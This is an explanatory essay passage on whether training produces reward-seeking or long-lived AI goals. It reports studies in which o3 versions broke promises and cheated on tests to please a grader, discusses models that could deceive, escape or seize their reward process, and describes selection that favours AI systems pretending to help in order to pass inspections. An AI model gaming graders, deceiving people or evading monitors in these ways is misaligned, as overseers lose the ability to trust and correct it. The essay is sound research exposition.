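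Both copies then wrote code. If each tended to use the marks it believed the grader preferred, the difference between the copies measured how far the model sided with the grader. The researchers had first tried giving a model documents about only one authority, but models inferred that other authorities would want the same thing. Giving two authorities opposing preferences removed this ambiguity.

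They applied the method to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run that was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They tested three matters of coding style on 14 sets of tasks, setting the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, a fictional European law. On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against each of the others. Choices between two authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more sensitive to authority in general.

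Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested honesty. In one task, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could then finish the job only by using it. The documents indicated either that the grader rewarded finishing the job while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse.

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the job | Broke its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty |
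|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often in the 87% condition as it had before it read any documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it keep its promise almost every time. A developer who saw only that behaviour might conclude that the model valued honesty. In one case from the other condition, the model recalled that the leadership treated a broken commitment as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would only run tests on the code, and then made the promise and broke it. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced similar results.

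Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to cheat on programming tests. For the one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favour of the grader on one matter of style rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it rose from 2 to 15 points.

The main evidence comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Companies give models safety training before release, so the released o3 might behave differently. Still, the study shows that reinforcement learning can make a model's apparent values depend more on what it thinks is being scored. Related evidence comes from Anthropic, which reported, according to Højmark and colleagues, that a monitor reading the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 found signs of awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training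 episodes. In their summary of the study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), they point out that being aware of a grader is not the same as working for its approval.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

A possible explanation is that thinking about the grader is useful in almost every kind of training task. Suppose a developer has enough computing power for 10,000 attempts and splits them evenly among 10 kinds of task. A trick that works on only one kind of task can then be strengthened in 1,000 attempts, or in only 10 if there are 1,000 kinds of task. The habit of asking what the grader rewards can be strengthened in all 10,000 attempts either way, as long as what the model learns about the grader on one task carries over to the others.

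*Physics of RL*, an essay that examines this idea with a toy mathematical model, finds that reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, provided the training is varied enough. In the model, each time reward-seeking starts out ten times rarer, the variety of training needed for it to dominate grows by a roughly constant factor.

Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues set out a more general framework in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026). Their method, trait selection decomposition, quantifies the pressures that make a trait more or less common during reinforcement learning, and they checked it on several training set-ups. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as reward-seeking.

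This complicates the lesson from CoinRun. Varied training stopped the agent from confusing the coin with the end of the level, because the two goals no longer earned the same reward. But if the grader always rewards what the developers intended, varied training can't separate the goal of satisfying the grader from the goal of doing what the developers intended. Both goals are useful in every environment, so varied training could reinforce both. When the grader makes a mistake, however, a model that aims to satisfy the grader scores higher than one that aims to do what the developers intended.

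### How far ahead would a reward-seeker plan?

A model that wants to score well on every task has something like a single goal, and it might even be a coherent optimiser during each task. But Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes the classic reward-seeker as wanting a high reward on the current episode, and such a goal ends with the episode.

This is a much sharper limit than the gradual discounting Bostrom considered, which wouldn't stop an agent from launching space probes. An agent that cares only about today's episode would have to spend resources on a probe before the cut-off, and any benefit would come too late to matter to it. It would give up any amount of reward tomorrow for a slightly better score today, and would have no reason to build anything that lasts beyond the episode.

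A reward-seeker could have a longer horizon if it wanted reward as a means to something else. A schemer in Carlsmith's sense would also side with the grader in Højmark and colleagues' tests. They say their measure doesn't distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that uses approval to avoid modification or gain influence. So the rise they found is compatible with a planning horizon of minutes or centuries.

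There is some reason to expect the shorter horizon. Redwood Research suggests that a schemer's additional long-term reasoning may atrophy, because training rewards the good score, not the distant plan behind it. A model that had learned to consider only what would score well would do as well with less effort. On the other hand, developers are training models on longer tasks, and a model motivated to score well on a year-long project would need a horizon of at least a year. Redwood Research also treats reward-seeking as one of a family of motives to do well in training and evaluation. If a model's motive in this family were to survive successive rounds of training, it would have to plan beyond any single round.

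A model with a short horizon can still be harmful. Carlsmith notes that a model which cares only about the current episode could deceive people, or even try to escape or take over, to get its reward, especially if the episode were long. Højmark and colleagues add that a reward-seeker might try to seize control of the process that gives the reward. Its behaviour is harder to predict when nobody is grading it. The approval it had been pursuing would then be undefined, so nothing would tie its behaviour to what the developers wanted. If such a model were meant to pursue one goal for a million years, it could have no definite goal for nearly all of that time.

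### Are learned values just bundles of habits?

Another objection is that training doesn't give a model any objective. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (2023), an essay by the pseudonymous writer DragonGod, argues that the values of humans, animals and present AI systems influence their decisions differently in different contexts. A person may be generous when a friend is in trouble and greedy around food, without any fixed rate at which they would trade one for the other. If learning generally produces such values, a trained superintelligent system may have them too, in which case no single utility function would describe what it wants.

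Alexander Turner argued in 2022 that reinforcement learning strengthens whatever patterns of thought led to a reward, and that those patterns need not include any thought of reward. A CoinRun agent can learn to jump over lava without representing the coin, the points or the end of the level. A level with the wall on the left could test whether the agent is searching for the wall or acting from habit. An agent that wanted to reach the wall should turn round once it could see where the wall was, while one with a habit of moving right would keep going.

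The usual reply is that habits fail in new situations. The long projects Soares considered are full of such situations, so training on them should favour a model that can search for ways to reach its goal. Habits that undo each other's work would also face the pressure towards coherence that Grace described.

The reply is a good argument that capable models will search, but a model could use the same ability to search for different things in different contexts. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously and contrasts "clean" with "messy" goal-directedness. In a messy model, the goal isn't stored separately from the model's skills, and may consist of "a tangled kludge of local heuristics, patterns of attention, impulses". Humans are messy in this way, and some of them still carry out elaborate deceptions. But a messy goal would be harder for a schemer to protect, since each adjustment to the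 model's skills might also change the goal.

Højmark and colleagues' experiments give some evidence on both sides. Their documents never mentioned the tricks Redwood Research's models had learned for cheating on tests, yet these models had become more responsive to the grader's preferences about coding style. A narrow habit of editing test files wouldn't explain that, so they had probably learned something more general.

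In the o3 run, however, the increase varied widely by task. It was large on short programming problems and on the task with the promise, but smaller and less certain on ethical dilemmas and more realistic programming exercises. The researchers don't know why, but the model may have recalled the invented documents less often in those settings. The researchers treat reward-seeking as a property of a model in a particular range of situations, which fits the view that values depend on context. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* likewise describes the misbehaviour of current systems, such as writing the expected test answers straight into the code, as "still somewhat incoherent", though it increasingly resembles a general motive to score well.

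## Can a goal last millions of years, or will competition change it?

Even if training or some later process gives an AI system a goal for the distant future, the system must keep that goal through learning, copying, accidents and rivalry to be a coherent optimiser over a million years. Human history gives little reason to expect such persistence. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century.

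Value drift is a change in the ultimate goals of an agent or institution, either during its existence or across its successors. Some researchers think advanced AI would make it possible to prevent value drift almost completely. Others think competition will favour whichever goals help a system spread, whatever its makers intended.

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in detail that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make it possible to build institutions that pursue any of a wide variety of goals for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. AGI here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and lock-in is an event that settles some important feature of the long-term future. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, published the paper. Finnveden,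 Riedel and Shulman say much less about whether anyone would choose to build such institutions.

In their account, past regimes fell for reasons that AI could remove. Leaders died and their successors disagreed with them, soldiers joined coups, and new technologies favoured new values. Farming, for example, probably made people more accepting of hierarchy. AI systems don't age, and a regime whose soldiers and officials were all AI systems that shared its goal would not depend on anyone who might turn against it. Such an institution would in effect be many copies of one agent.

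### Storing the goal in a mind

A written rule becomes harder to apply as the world changes. Nobody can find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about modern technologies, because they didn't write down enough of their views. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose that an institution store its goal as a mind that understands it. This could be a whole-brain emulation (a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain) or an AI system that has spent a long time discussing borderline cases with the institution's founders. For each difficult case, the institution would start a fresh copy of the stored mind, explain the situation and ask for a judgement.

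The philosopher William MacAskill describes a similar arrangement in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). A dominant power has an AGI enforce a constitution, stores copies of the AGI in several places, and reloads the original to check that the working versions still have the same aims. He compares this to being able to ask the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means.

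Human minds could be bad at preserving a goal, though. MacAskill suggests that Stalin's regime could have lasted indefinitely if he had been able to fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that people's goals are partly about themselves, so copies of one person could end up in conflict. Each copy of Stalin, for example, might want to be the one in charge. An AI system that cared only about an outcome, not who brought it about, would avoid this problem.

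### Redundant copies and error correction

Suppose an institution keeps three copies of its goal in different places. In any year, each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of becoming corrupted, independently of the others. Once a year, the institution compares the copies and repairs any that disagrees with the other two. The majority fails only if at least two copies become corrupted in the same year. If *p* is the yearly chance of corruption, the probability of this is

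3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³ ≈ 3*p*² = 3 × 10⁻¹²,

or about 3 in a trillion. Over a billion years, that adds up to a risk of about 0.3%. With five copies, three would have to fail in the same year, which has a probability of about 10*p*³, or 1 in 100,000 trillion.

| Copies | Chance of failure in one year | Over a billion years | Over a trillion years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | Almost certain | Almost certain |
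| 3 | 3 × 10⁻¹² | 0.3% | 95% |
| 5 | 1 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 0.000001% | 0.001% |

Regular repair is essential. If nobody repaired the three copies for a million years, each would have a 63% chance of being corrupted by the end. There would then be a 69% chance that the majority would fail, which makes three unrepaired copies less reliable than one.

The method also works for large amounts of data. Suppose each bit of a petabyte (a million gigabytes) has a 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ chance of flipping each day, roughly the failure rate of one kind of computer memory, and the computer compares copies daily. With three copies of every bit, about two million errors would get through in a billion years. With five copies, the chance of even one error would be about 1 in 10,000. Some codes are more efficient than plain copying. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the noisy-channel theorem, which shows that for long enough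 messages, a fixed proportion of extra data can make the probability of error as small as one likes.

An institution also has to think and act, and an error in one step of a computation can spread to every later step. To prevent this, the institution can split the computation into parts, run each part on several machines, and pass on the most common answer. Each added machine cuts the error rate by a roughly constant factor. For a computation of *w* operations, the number of machines needed to keep the overall risk constant therefore grows in proportion to log *w*, and the total work grows as *w* log *w*. Going from a million operations to a trillion doubles the logarithm, so the protected computation takes two million times as much work, compared with one million times without protection.

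All these calculations assume that errors are independent. Suppose there is also a one-in-a-billion chance each year of an event that corrupts every copy at once, such as a fault in the program that repairs them. Over a billion years, the chance of at least one such event is 63%, however many copies the institution has.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think it is fair to assume that small hardware faults are independent, but not large accidents. An error-correcting code can't save data if a meteor destroys the whole computer. They propose spreading copies across the Earth and eventually across space, so that a single accident can't destroy them all. Distance gives less protection against a software flaw or a computer attack, because copies that run the same program share its weaknesses. Their main uncertainty about how much control an institution would need is cybersecurity.

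### Change through learning

Error correction ensures that a computer stores its data and runs its programs correctly, but it does not stop a correctly running program from changing its own goal, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman acknowledge. An AI system that acts in the world has to learn new facts and adjust how it thinks. This learning need not affect its goal if the goal is stored separately from its skills, an arrangement Carlsmith called clean goal-directedness. If the goal and skills are mixed together, as they seem to be in humans, any new experience might shift the goal. A change in the agent's concepts could also make it unclear what its goal refers to.

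One proposed solution is to give the most authority to systems that have learned the least since their last test. An institution can reset an AI system to a tested state whenever the system's work doesn't need a long memory. A system that must research one subject for years needs that memory, so copies that spend much less time on the subject would have to approve each new insight or design. For important decisions, the institution could start many copies of the original mind, give each the evidence in a different order, let them discuss it, and take a majority vote.

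Voting among copies, like averaging a model's answers, removes random errors but not consistent ones. If a new argument persuades one copy to abandon the goal, it may well persuade the others, because they have the same mind. Less-informed supervisors could notice the change, but they might also reject a conclusion that the founders would have accepted if they had known what the copies know.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman therefore need a way to tell drift from learning. They suggest treating a change as drift if a fair summary of the new reasoning would convince the earlier version that its successor had broken a rule the earlier version never wanted broken. Another sign of drift is that copies reach different conclusions when given the same arguments in a different order. If the institution can't settle whether a change is drift, it can choose a safe but inferior option and keep its systems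 away from whatever caused the difficulty.

In the extreme case, an institution could forbid philosophy or stop technological progress altogether. Values that people would reject if they thought carefully about them could then last because nobody was allowed to examine them. The institution would be stable, but it might not develop the technology to leave Earth before the planet becomes uninhabitable.

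Tests could also miss a system that behaves well in every situation the testers can simulate but badly in one that it can recognise and they can't produce. For example, it might behave badly when given the factors of a very large number, which are hard to find but easy to check. The three suggest supervising the system whenever it receives such an input, or examining its internal computations for bad intentions.

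They are less confident about alignment and drift than about the rest of their argument. They know of no convincing objection to complete stability, but they can't list and rule out every possible source of drift. They are most confident that a civilisation could stay stable for millions of years on Earth, since it could safely stagnate completely. Leaving aside aliens, they think it's more likely than not that a society could stay stable for a trillion years.

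### Dominance, alignment and the outer limits

The strongest version of the argument requires an institution that has no serious military or economic rival and wants to stay dominant. It could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else and use them for surveillance. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think the institution would mainly have to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space.

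The institution must also be able to give AI systems the goal it wants. Nobody can yet do this reliably, but the problem is easier for a dominant institution than for a company in a race, because the institution would need only human-level AI. It could also use slow and expensive methods of checking its systems, since it could ban faster ones. If people fail to solve alignment, the three expect misaligned AI systems to end up ruling the world. They do not discuss whether those systems could build stable institutions of their own.

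Natural disasters threaten AI systems less than they threaten people. The philosopher Toby Ord estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from natural causes at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, humanity would have a 63% chance of suffering one within a million years. But asteroids and supervolcanoes threaten people worldwide mainly by filling the air with dust and killing plants. AI systems with nuclear power or several years of stored energy could survive until the air cleared.

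Three things could still end the institution's rule. Usable energy will eventually run out. Some physical event might disrupt the whole universe, though standard cosmology predicts none. The institution might also meet an alien civilisation as strong as itself, though the models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite suggest this is probably billions of years away. About 150 billion years from now, the expansion of space will have put all but a few dozen nearby galaxies out of reach, and an institution that ruled such a group by then would never meet another outsider.

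### How temporary power could become permanent

MacAskill's essay extends the argument to a world with no single dominant institution. He defines persistent path-dependence as effects that could easily have gone another way, that last for much of civilisation's future, and that predictably make the future better or worse. He argues that history's constant flux so far doesn't rule out such effects, though critics often object that it means nothing done now will matter in a million years. He compares history to a roulette wheel, where the ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always ends up in one slot.

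He gives several reasons to expect society to settle. People may stop dying of old age, so those in power could keep it. People may also be able to choose the preferences of their children and of the AI systems they create. A dictator whose subjects all had suitable preferences would need no secret police. They may be able to edit their own minds too, so a zealot could choose to become incapable of doubt. Once a civilisation had discovered every important technology, no invention would upset the balance of power again.

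A ruler would not need all these powers at the start. A government that can hold power for 10 years might use the time to make itself secure for another 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. MacAskill calls this lock-in escape velocity. If each period is twice as long as the last, seventeen of them cover more than a million years. A government with a 99% chance of surviving each period has a 0.99¹⁷, or about 84%, chance of surviving them all. If it instead kept facing a 1% risk of losing power every decade, it would have only an even chance of lasting 700 years. But the 84% figure depends heavily on the assumed 99%. With a 90% chance of surviving each period, the government would have only a 17% chance of lasting through all seventeen.

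Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that if a changing society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it never leaves, it will almost certainly enter one eventually. At 0.1% a year, the chance of avoiding every such state for 10,000 years is less than 1 in 20,000.

MacAskill estimates that events this century will reduce the variance in how good or bad the future might be by about a third, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or AI takeover. This is a personal judgement, and it leaves most of the variance to be resolved later. People could also use many of the mechanisms he describes to preserve a broad constitution or a way of making decisions, so the future could stay on one path without a single agent maximising one utility function.

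### Selection among competing AI systems

In the scenarios of lasting control, somebody decides which AI systems exist. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, model what happens when natural selection determines this instead. Developers copy successful systems, training introduces variation, and the systems compete for computing power. Under these conditions, AI systems can evolve even if none of them has the goal of reproducing.

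The model consists of lineages. Each lineage is a family of AI systems with shared weights and a policy that passes from one cycle of training and deployment to the next. In each cycle, every system either uses all its resources to replicate or gives up a fraction *c* of them to help humans. The lineage's policy sets how often its systems help.

Suppose humans at first control which systems get copied and fill the population with helpful ones, and then this control ends. Lo and Zhao prove that if the policy with the highest long-run growth rate is present, the population converges on it, whatever mixture the humans had installed. If helping brings no advantage, the least helpful policy present takes over. They give an example in which helping uses 5% of a system's resources each cycle and a human generation lasts 50 cycles. After one generation, the size of a fully helpful lineage relative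 to a purely selfish one falls to 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, of what it was.

In Lo and Zhao's model, selection erases the starting conditions, which is close to the opposite of path-dependence. MacAskill, by contrast, expects them to matter for as long as civilisation lasts.

Selection doesn't always work against helpfulness. Systems in a lineage share software and hardware, so one failure can disable them all. If humans then restore only the systems that helped them, helping acts as insurance. Let *p* be the chance of such a failure in each cycle, and *h* the lineage's ability to restore itself as a fraction of the humans' ability to restore it. If humans always identify the helpful systems correctly, the policy that grows fastest helps in a share of cases equal to

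*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*) × *h*,

or to the nearest possible share if this is below 0 or above 1. With a 5% chance of failure, a 10% cost and no ability to self-restore, the best policy helps half the time. A purely selfish lineage in those conditions dies out at the first failure. With a 2% chance of failure and the same cost, helping disappears once a lineage is about a fifth as good at restoring itself as humans are at restoring it. A superintelligent system would presumably pass that point.

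Selection can be slow on a human scale. Lo and Zhao simulated three populations that began with mostly helpful systems, in conditions that favoured helping between 20% and 48% of the time. After one human generation, the average share of helpful actions was still at least 87%, so an observer might see little change in a lifetime. The median time to get close to the favoured policy was between 12 and 45 human generations, or about 1,400 years for the slowest population.

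The authors present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts, because nobody can yet estimate most of the quantities involved. They also define alignment by behaviour and don't model the systems' goals. An intelligent system might foresee the selection pressure and act to stop it, which the lineages in their model can't do.

### Do agents with different goals compete equally well?

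Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have a reply to evolutionary arguments of this kind. If people can give AI systems any final goal, and systems with different final goals are equally good at acquiring resources, defending themselves and making copies, then selection would not favour one goal over another. A system whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to write poems would both spend everything on growth first, and make their paperclips and poems later.

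Lo and Zhao's model supports this reply in one respect. The selfish lineage gains on the helpful one only because helping reduces a lineage's growth by some fraction *c* per cycle. If *c* is zero, the two grow equally fast on average and their relative numbers stay the same. But for those numbers to stay nearly the same over very long times, *c* must be extremely close to zero. After *k* cycles, the slower lineage's size relative to its rival is multiplied by about (1 − *c*)*ᵏ*. If a cycle lasts six months, which gives roughly Lo and Zhao's 50 cycles per human generation, the slower lineage's relative size halves at the following rates.

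| Cost per cycle | Time to halve |
|---|---|
| 5% | About 7 years |
| 0.01% | About 3,500 years |
| 0.0001% | About 350,000 years |
| 0 | Never |

A disadvantage of one part in a million, too small for anyone to notice, would reduce a lineage to about an eighth of its original relative size in a million years and to almost nothing in ten million.

Some goals may slow a system's growth, if only slightly. A system that wants to protect the humans alive today can't postpone the work for a million years, and a rival that cares less about them will grow faster while it does that work. Other goals rule out profitable actions, such as breaking promises or mining a planet that somebody values. Even among systems that only want paperclips, those willing to wait will outgrow those that want some immediately. Competition would then favour goals that can wait and don't restrict what a system does, though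 many different goals of this kind might survive.

Preserving the goal also takes resources. Storing five copies of a few important minds takes almost none, but storing five copies of everything the system computes would be a serious handicap. Supervising, testing and resetting also use resources, and they prevent a system from making full use of what it has learned. A lineage that skipped some of these precautions might grow slightly faster until something went wrong. But the precautions might save more resources than they use by preventing mistakes, in which case competition would favour them.

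The reply is stronger if one coalition is already dominant. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that a small advantage from one side's values may decide a contest between near equals, but would not let a powerless group overthrow a coalition with unlimited numbers of loyal AI systems. A dominant coalition could also prevent rivals from growing at all, so any advantage they had could not compound.

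### Whether error correction can keep up with selection

A dominant institution would still contain billions of AI systems, and selection could act among them. A variant that was copied slightly more often than the others would spread, whether or not it served the institution's goal. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that evolution depends on copying errors. Viruses evolve because their genetic material sometimes changes when they reproduce, but digital error correction can make such errors almost impossible when AI systems are copied.

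Lo and Zhao's result gives this answer some support. Selection can only act on policies that are present, so a population can't reach the fastest-growing policy if it is absent, unless new variation arises. If all of an institution's systems had exactly the same goal, selection would have no differences in goals to act on. It is unclear whether the institution could keep those goals identical while its systems were learning.

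Some critics of AI control argue that error correction could not preserve a goal for millions of years. A memory chip can correct an error by comparing a bit with what it ought to be, but at higher levels it is much less clear what counts as an error. A neural network can have a harmful tendency even when every bit is correct, and the effects of that tendency depend on a world more complicated than any computer. These critics argue that monitoring all the effects of one part of the system takes a larger number of parts, which have effects of their own, so the monitor always misses something, and whatever it misses can spread.

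Defenders reply that an aligned superintelligence would see this danger as clearly as the critics do, and would design its successors to avoid it. It also wouldn't have to track every side effect, because a variation can change the institution's goal only if it survives resets, causes more copies of itself, and stays hidden while it becomes common. Most side effects, such as a little waste heat, do none of these things. The critics' argument is informal and doesn't show that a harmful variation of this kind must occur. But the defenders assume that the superintelligence can find a design it can verify is safe, which is part of the dispute.

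The critics' most convincing point is that a monitor can itself become a source of selection. Lo and Zhao give an example in which humans reduce the replication of AI systems they judge to be selfish, but misjudge 10% of the systems they evaluate. Helping reduces a system's growth by 10%, pretending to help reduces it by 15%, and escaping human control reduces it by 20%. Real helpfulness then wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of a system's offspring. If the penalty is weaker, open selfishness grows faster. If the penalty is 90%, mistaken punishment leaves helpful systems with only 82% of the growth an unpunished selfish system would have, while pretenders keep 85%. Harsher supervision can therefore fill a population with systems that are good at passing inspections. The range of safe penalties widens if humans make fewer errors or if pretending slows growth more,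 so the case that goals can last depends on inspectors that are very hard to fool.

### Inconsistent values as an adaptation

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, doubts that an agent with a single goal would do well in a changing world. An animal has many partly independent mechanisms, such as thirst, fear, curiosity and disgust, which respond to different circumstances, and it has no central measure of how well it is doing. If an animal approaching food hears a twig crack, for example, fear of a predator may take over from hunger. Heylighen considers the resulting inconsistency useful, because each mechanism keeps the others from going to extremes. He expects a truly intelligent AI system to need the same flexibility, and thinks one with a single goal would be confined to a narrow niche.

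Heylighen also argues that no physical machine could work out how to maximise a realistic utility function. In chess, a player has about 30 possible moves on each of about 60 turns, which gives roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸ sequences, more than the number of particles in the universe. The problem is harder in the real world, where a paperclip maximiser trying to remove every obstacle might replace wood with metal because of termites, then metal with concrete because of rust, and then have to deal with the concrete decaying. Values solve this problem by directing an agent's attention. He therefore rejects the assumption that intelligence and goals are independent.

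Heylighen's calculation rules out an exhaustive search, but chess programs don't need one to play far better than people, and they have a single aim. They use rules of thumb to decide which moves to examine. Similarly, a superintelligent agent with one goal could have something like fear, which would interrupt its plans whenever it detected a threat, because this helps it achieve the goal. His argument shows that an intelligent agent needs many ways of judging a situation, but these need not be separate final goals.

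Lo and Zhao's mathematical model shows how mixed behaviour can help a lineage survive. In the model, one disaster can kill every member of a lineage if they all act the same way, whereas some always survive if they act differently. But an agent that wanted only to maximise the lineage's long-run growth would choose the same mixture of behaviours.

Heylighen's case is strongest for events that nobody can foresee. Over a million years, an agent will face situations that neither it nor its designers imagined, and a value that seemed useless for most of that time might save it in one of them. If competition favours agents with many values whose influence changes with the circumstances, a long-lived agent might survive without ever having a single goal to preserve. That alone would not show that its values drift, since Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think an institution could preserve complicated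 values as well as simple ones.

### A goal spread across a galaxy

The Milky Way is about 100,000 light years wide. Since nothing travels faster than light, a settlement at one edge would wait 200,000 years for a settlement at the opposite edge to answer a question. In a million years, the two could exchange only five questions and answers. If a cycle of training and deployment took six months, each settlement would go through 400,000 cycles while waiting for one answer.

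Delays this long make distant copies bad at repairing one another. In the earlier example, each of three copies had a one-in-a-million chance of corruption per year. If they are compared every 200,000 years instead of every year, each copy has an 18% chance of becoming corrupted between comparisons, and the majority is wrong in about 9% of comparisons.

It is better for every settlement to keep several copies of the goal close together and repair them locally, but with enough settlements, some could still lose it. If each of 100 billion star systems kept five copies and had a 1 in 100 quadrillion chance of losing the goal each year, about a thousand systems would lose it over a billion years. With seven copies each, the expected number would fall below one, provided the errors were independent.

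Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think galactic distances are compatible with lock-in for this reason. An institution that only wanted to outlive the Earth could also stay within a few neighbouring solar systems, where messages take a few years to arrive. If it spread further, each expedition could carry the goal and a set of rules for settling any differences when two branches met again.

But local copies don't solve the problem of learning. The three would prefer an institution with a complicated goal to have one central authority to interpret it, because separate interpreters might come to disagree. A settlement 50,000 light years from the centre would have to wait 100,000 years for a ruling, so in practice it would decide for itself, and each decision could become a precedent for the next. Resetting its judges to their original state would help, but they would still need to learn about a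 world that the founders never saw.

Expansion could also restart competition. If independent groups raced to claim empty star systems, any group that stopped to pursue something else would fall behind. Selection would be strongest at the frontier, where it would favour traits that made colonists travel and multiply faster. A single power could avoid this race by launching every expedition itself, and launching them all might not take long. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total energy output could send small spacecraft to every star system in the galaxy at close to the speed of light.

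MacAskill thinks star systems may be easier to defend than to attack. If so, once groups had occupied the galaxy, each could keep what it had claimed indefinitely. This would largely end selection by conquest and protect the original distribution of goals. It would also protect any settlement whose goal had drifted, because its founders could no longer force it to change back.

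## Do language models have consistent preferences?

The arguments above are about hypothetical agents, but researchers can test part of the disagreement on existing language models. They ask a model to compare many pairs of outcomes, then check whether its preferences are complete and transitive enough for a utility function to describe them.

### Choices between about 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 language models pairs of short descriptions from a list of about 500, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked which state of the world they would prefer. The models had to answer "A" or "B". In most experiments the researchers asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options to cancel out any tendency to pick one letter.

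They then fitted a random-utility model to the answers. In a model of this kind, an outcome's utility varies from one occasion to the next around an average, following a bell curve. The probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where μ is an outcome's average utility, σ² is its variance, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. Suppose three outcomes have average utilities of 2, 1 and 0, each with a variance of 0.5. The formula then predicts that the language model will choose the first over the second 84% of the time, the second over the third 84% of the time, and the first over the third 98% of the time. If the language model usually chose the third over the first, its preferences would be circular and no set of averages would fit them.

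More capable models chose the same outcome more reliably when questions were repeated or the options reordered. Their preferences were also less often circular. For the largest models, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, compared with the 25% expected from random choices. As models grew, their fitted utilities also more accurately predicted answers that had not been used to fit them. Larger models also assigned gambles utilities closer to the average utility of their possible results, as expected utility theory requires.

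*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) repeated the basic procedure with seven newer models, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4% of held-back choices. Mazeika and colleagues also found that GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same across seven languages and when the question followed a long software problem. The models had some preferences that no developer is likely to have wanted. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, although it may deny this preference if asked directly.

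A model can choose decisively without having complete preferences. When GPT-4o had no clear preference, it often chose whichever option was labelled A, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet often chose B. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as how a model expresses indifference when it has to pick something, and averaging its choices over both orders of the options gives an even split. But an agent with a preferential gap could answer the same way, and only Thornley's test of slightly improving one option would distinguish the gap from indifference.

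### Later rewards and changed values

Mazeika and colleagues also tested how models discount future outcomes. They offered each model a choice between $1,000 now and a different sum after a delay of 1 to 60 months, and estimated how large the later sum had to be for the model to value the two equally. The main analysis excluded models whose answers showed no consistent pattern. For the rest, a hyperbolic curve fitted better as models became more capable, and an exponential curve fitted worse.

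Under exponential discounting, a reward's weight falls by the same proportion with each month of delay. Under hyperbolic discounting, the weight of a reward *n* months away is 1 ÷ (1 + *kn*), which falls quickly at first and then more slowly. With *k* = 0.1, a reward has a weight of 45% at one year and 14% at five years. An exponential curve with the same weight at one year falls to 2% at five years.

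The researchers concluded that larger models place considerable weight on the future. A hyperbolic curve alone doesn't establish this, because a hyperbolic discounter with a large *k* cares little about next year. If the example's curve continued for a million years, an outcome at the end would have a weight of slightly less than one millionth, while the exponential curve would give it practically none. But the longest delay in the experiment was five years, and the rewards were money that the models would never receive. Hyperbolic discounting can also make an agent abandon its earlier plans.

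The researchers also tested goal persistence by describing futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The more strongly a model held its present preference, the lower it tended to rate such a future, and this tendency was stronger in larger models. This fits Omohundro and Bostrom's prediction that agents will want to keep their goals. Mazeika and colleagues point out that the result doesn't show present models actively resisting changes to their values.

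### A test with ladders

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, doubted that this amounts to a coherent set of values. They reasoned that someone who prefers A to B should normally also prefer an improved version of A to B. To test this, they took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and used Claude Opus 4.6 to write a seven-step ladder for each. The original outcome was step 4, and one feature of it was worse in the three steps below and better in the three above. People revised the faulty ladders, and the researchers kept only the ladders whose steps GPT-5.5 put in the intended order.

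They compared every step with the same 30 statements from outside the ladder. They asked each question 20 times, ten with the two options in each order. For each ladder and comparison statement, this gives a curve of how often the model chose the ladder's outcome at each step. A curve passes if it never falls.

Suppose a ladder runs from a very poor electricity generator to an excellent one, and the comparison statement is about receiving a kayak. Two models might choose the generator this often:

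| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 65% | 75% | 90% |
| Failing curve | 10% | 20% | 35% | 50% | 45% | 75% | 90% |

The second curve fails because the model chose the generator less often after the generator had improved. With 20 trials, the fall from 50% to 45% is a difference of one answer.

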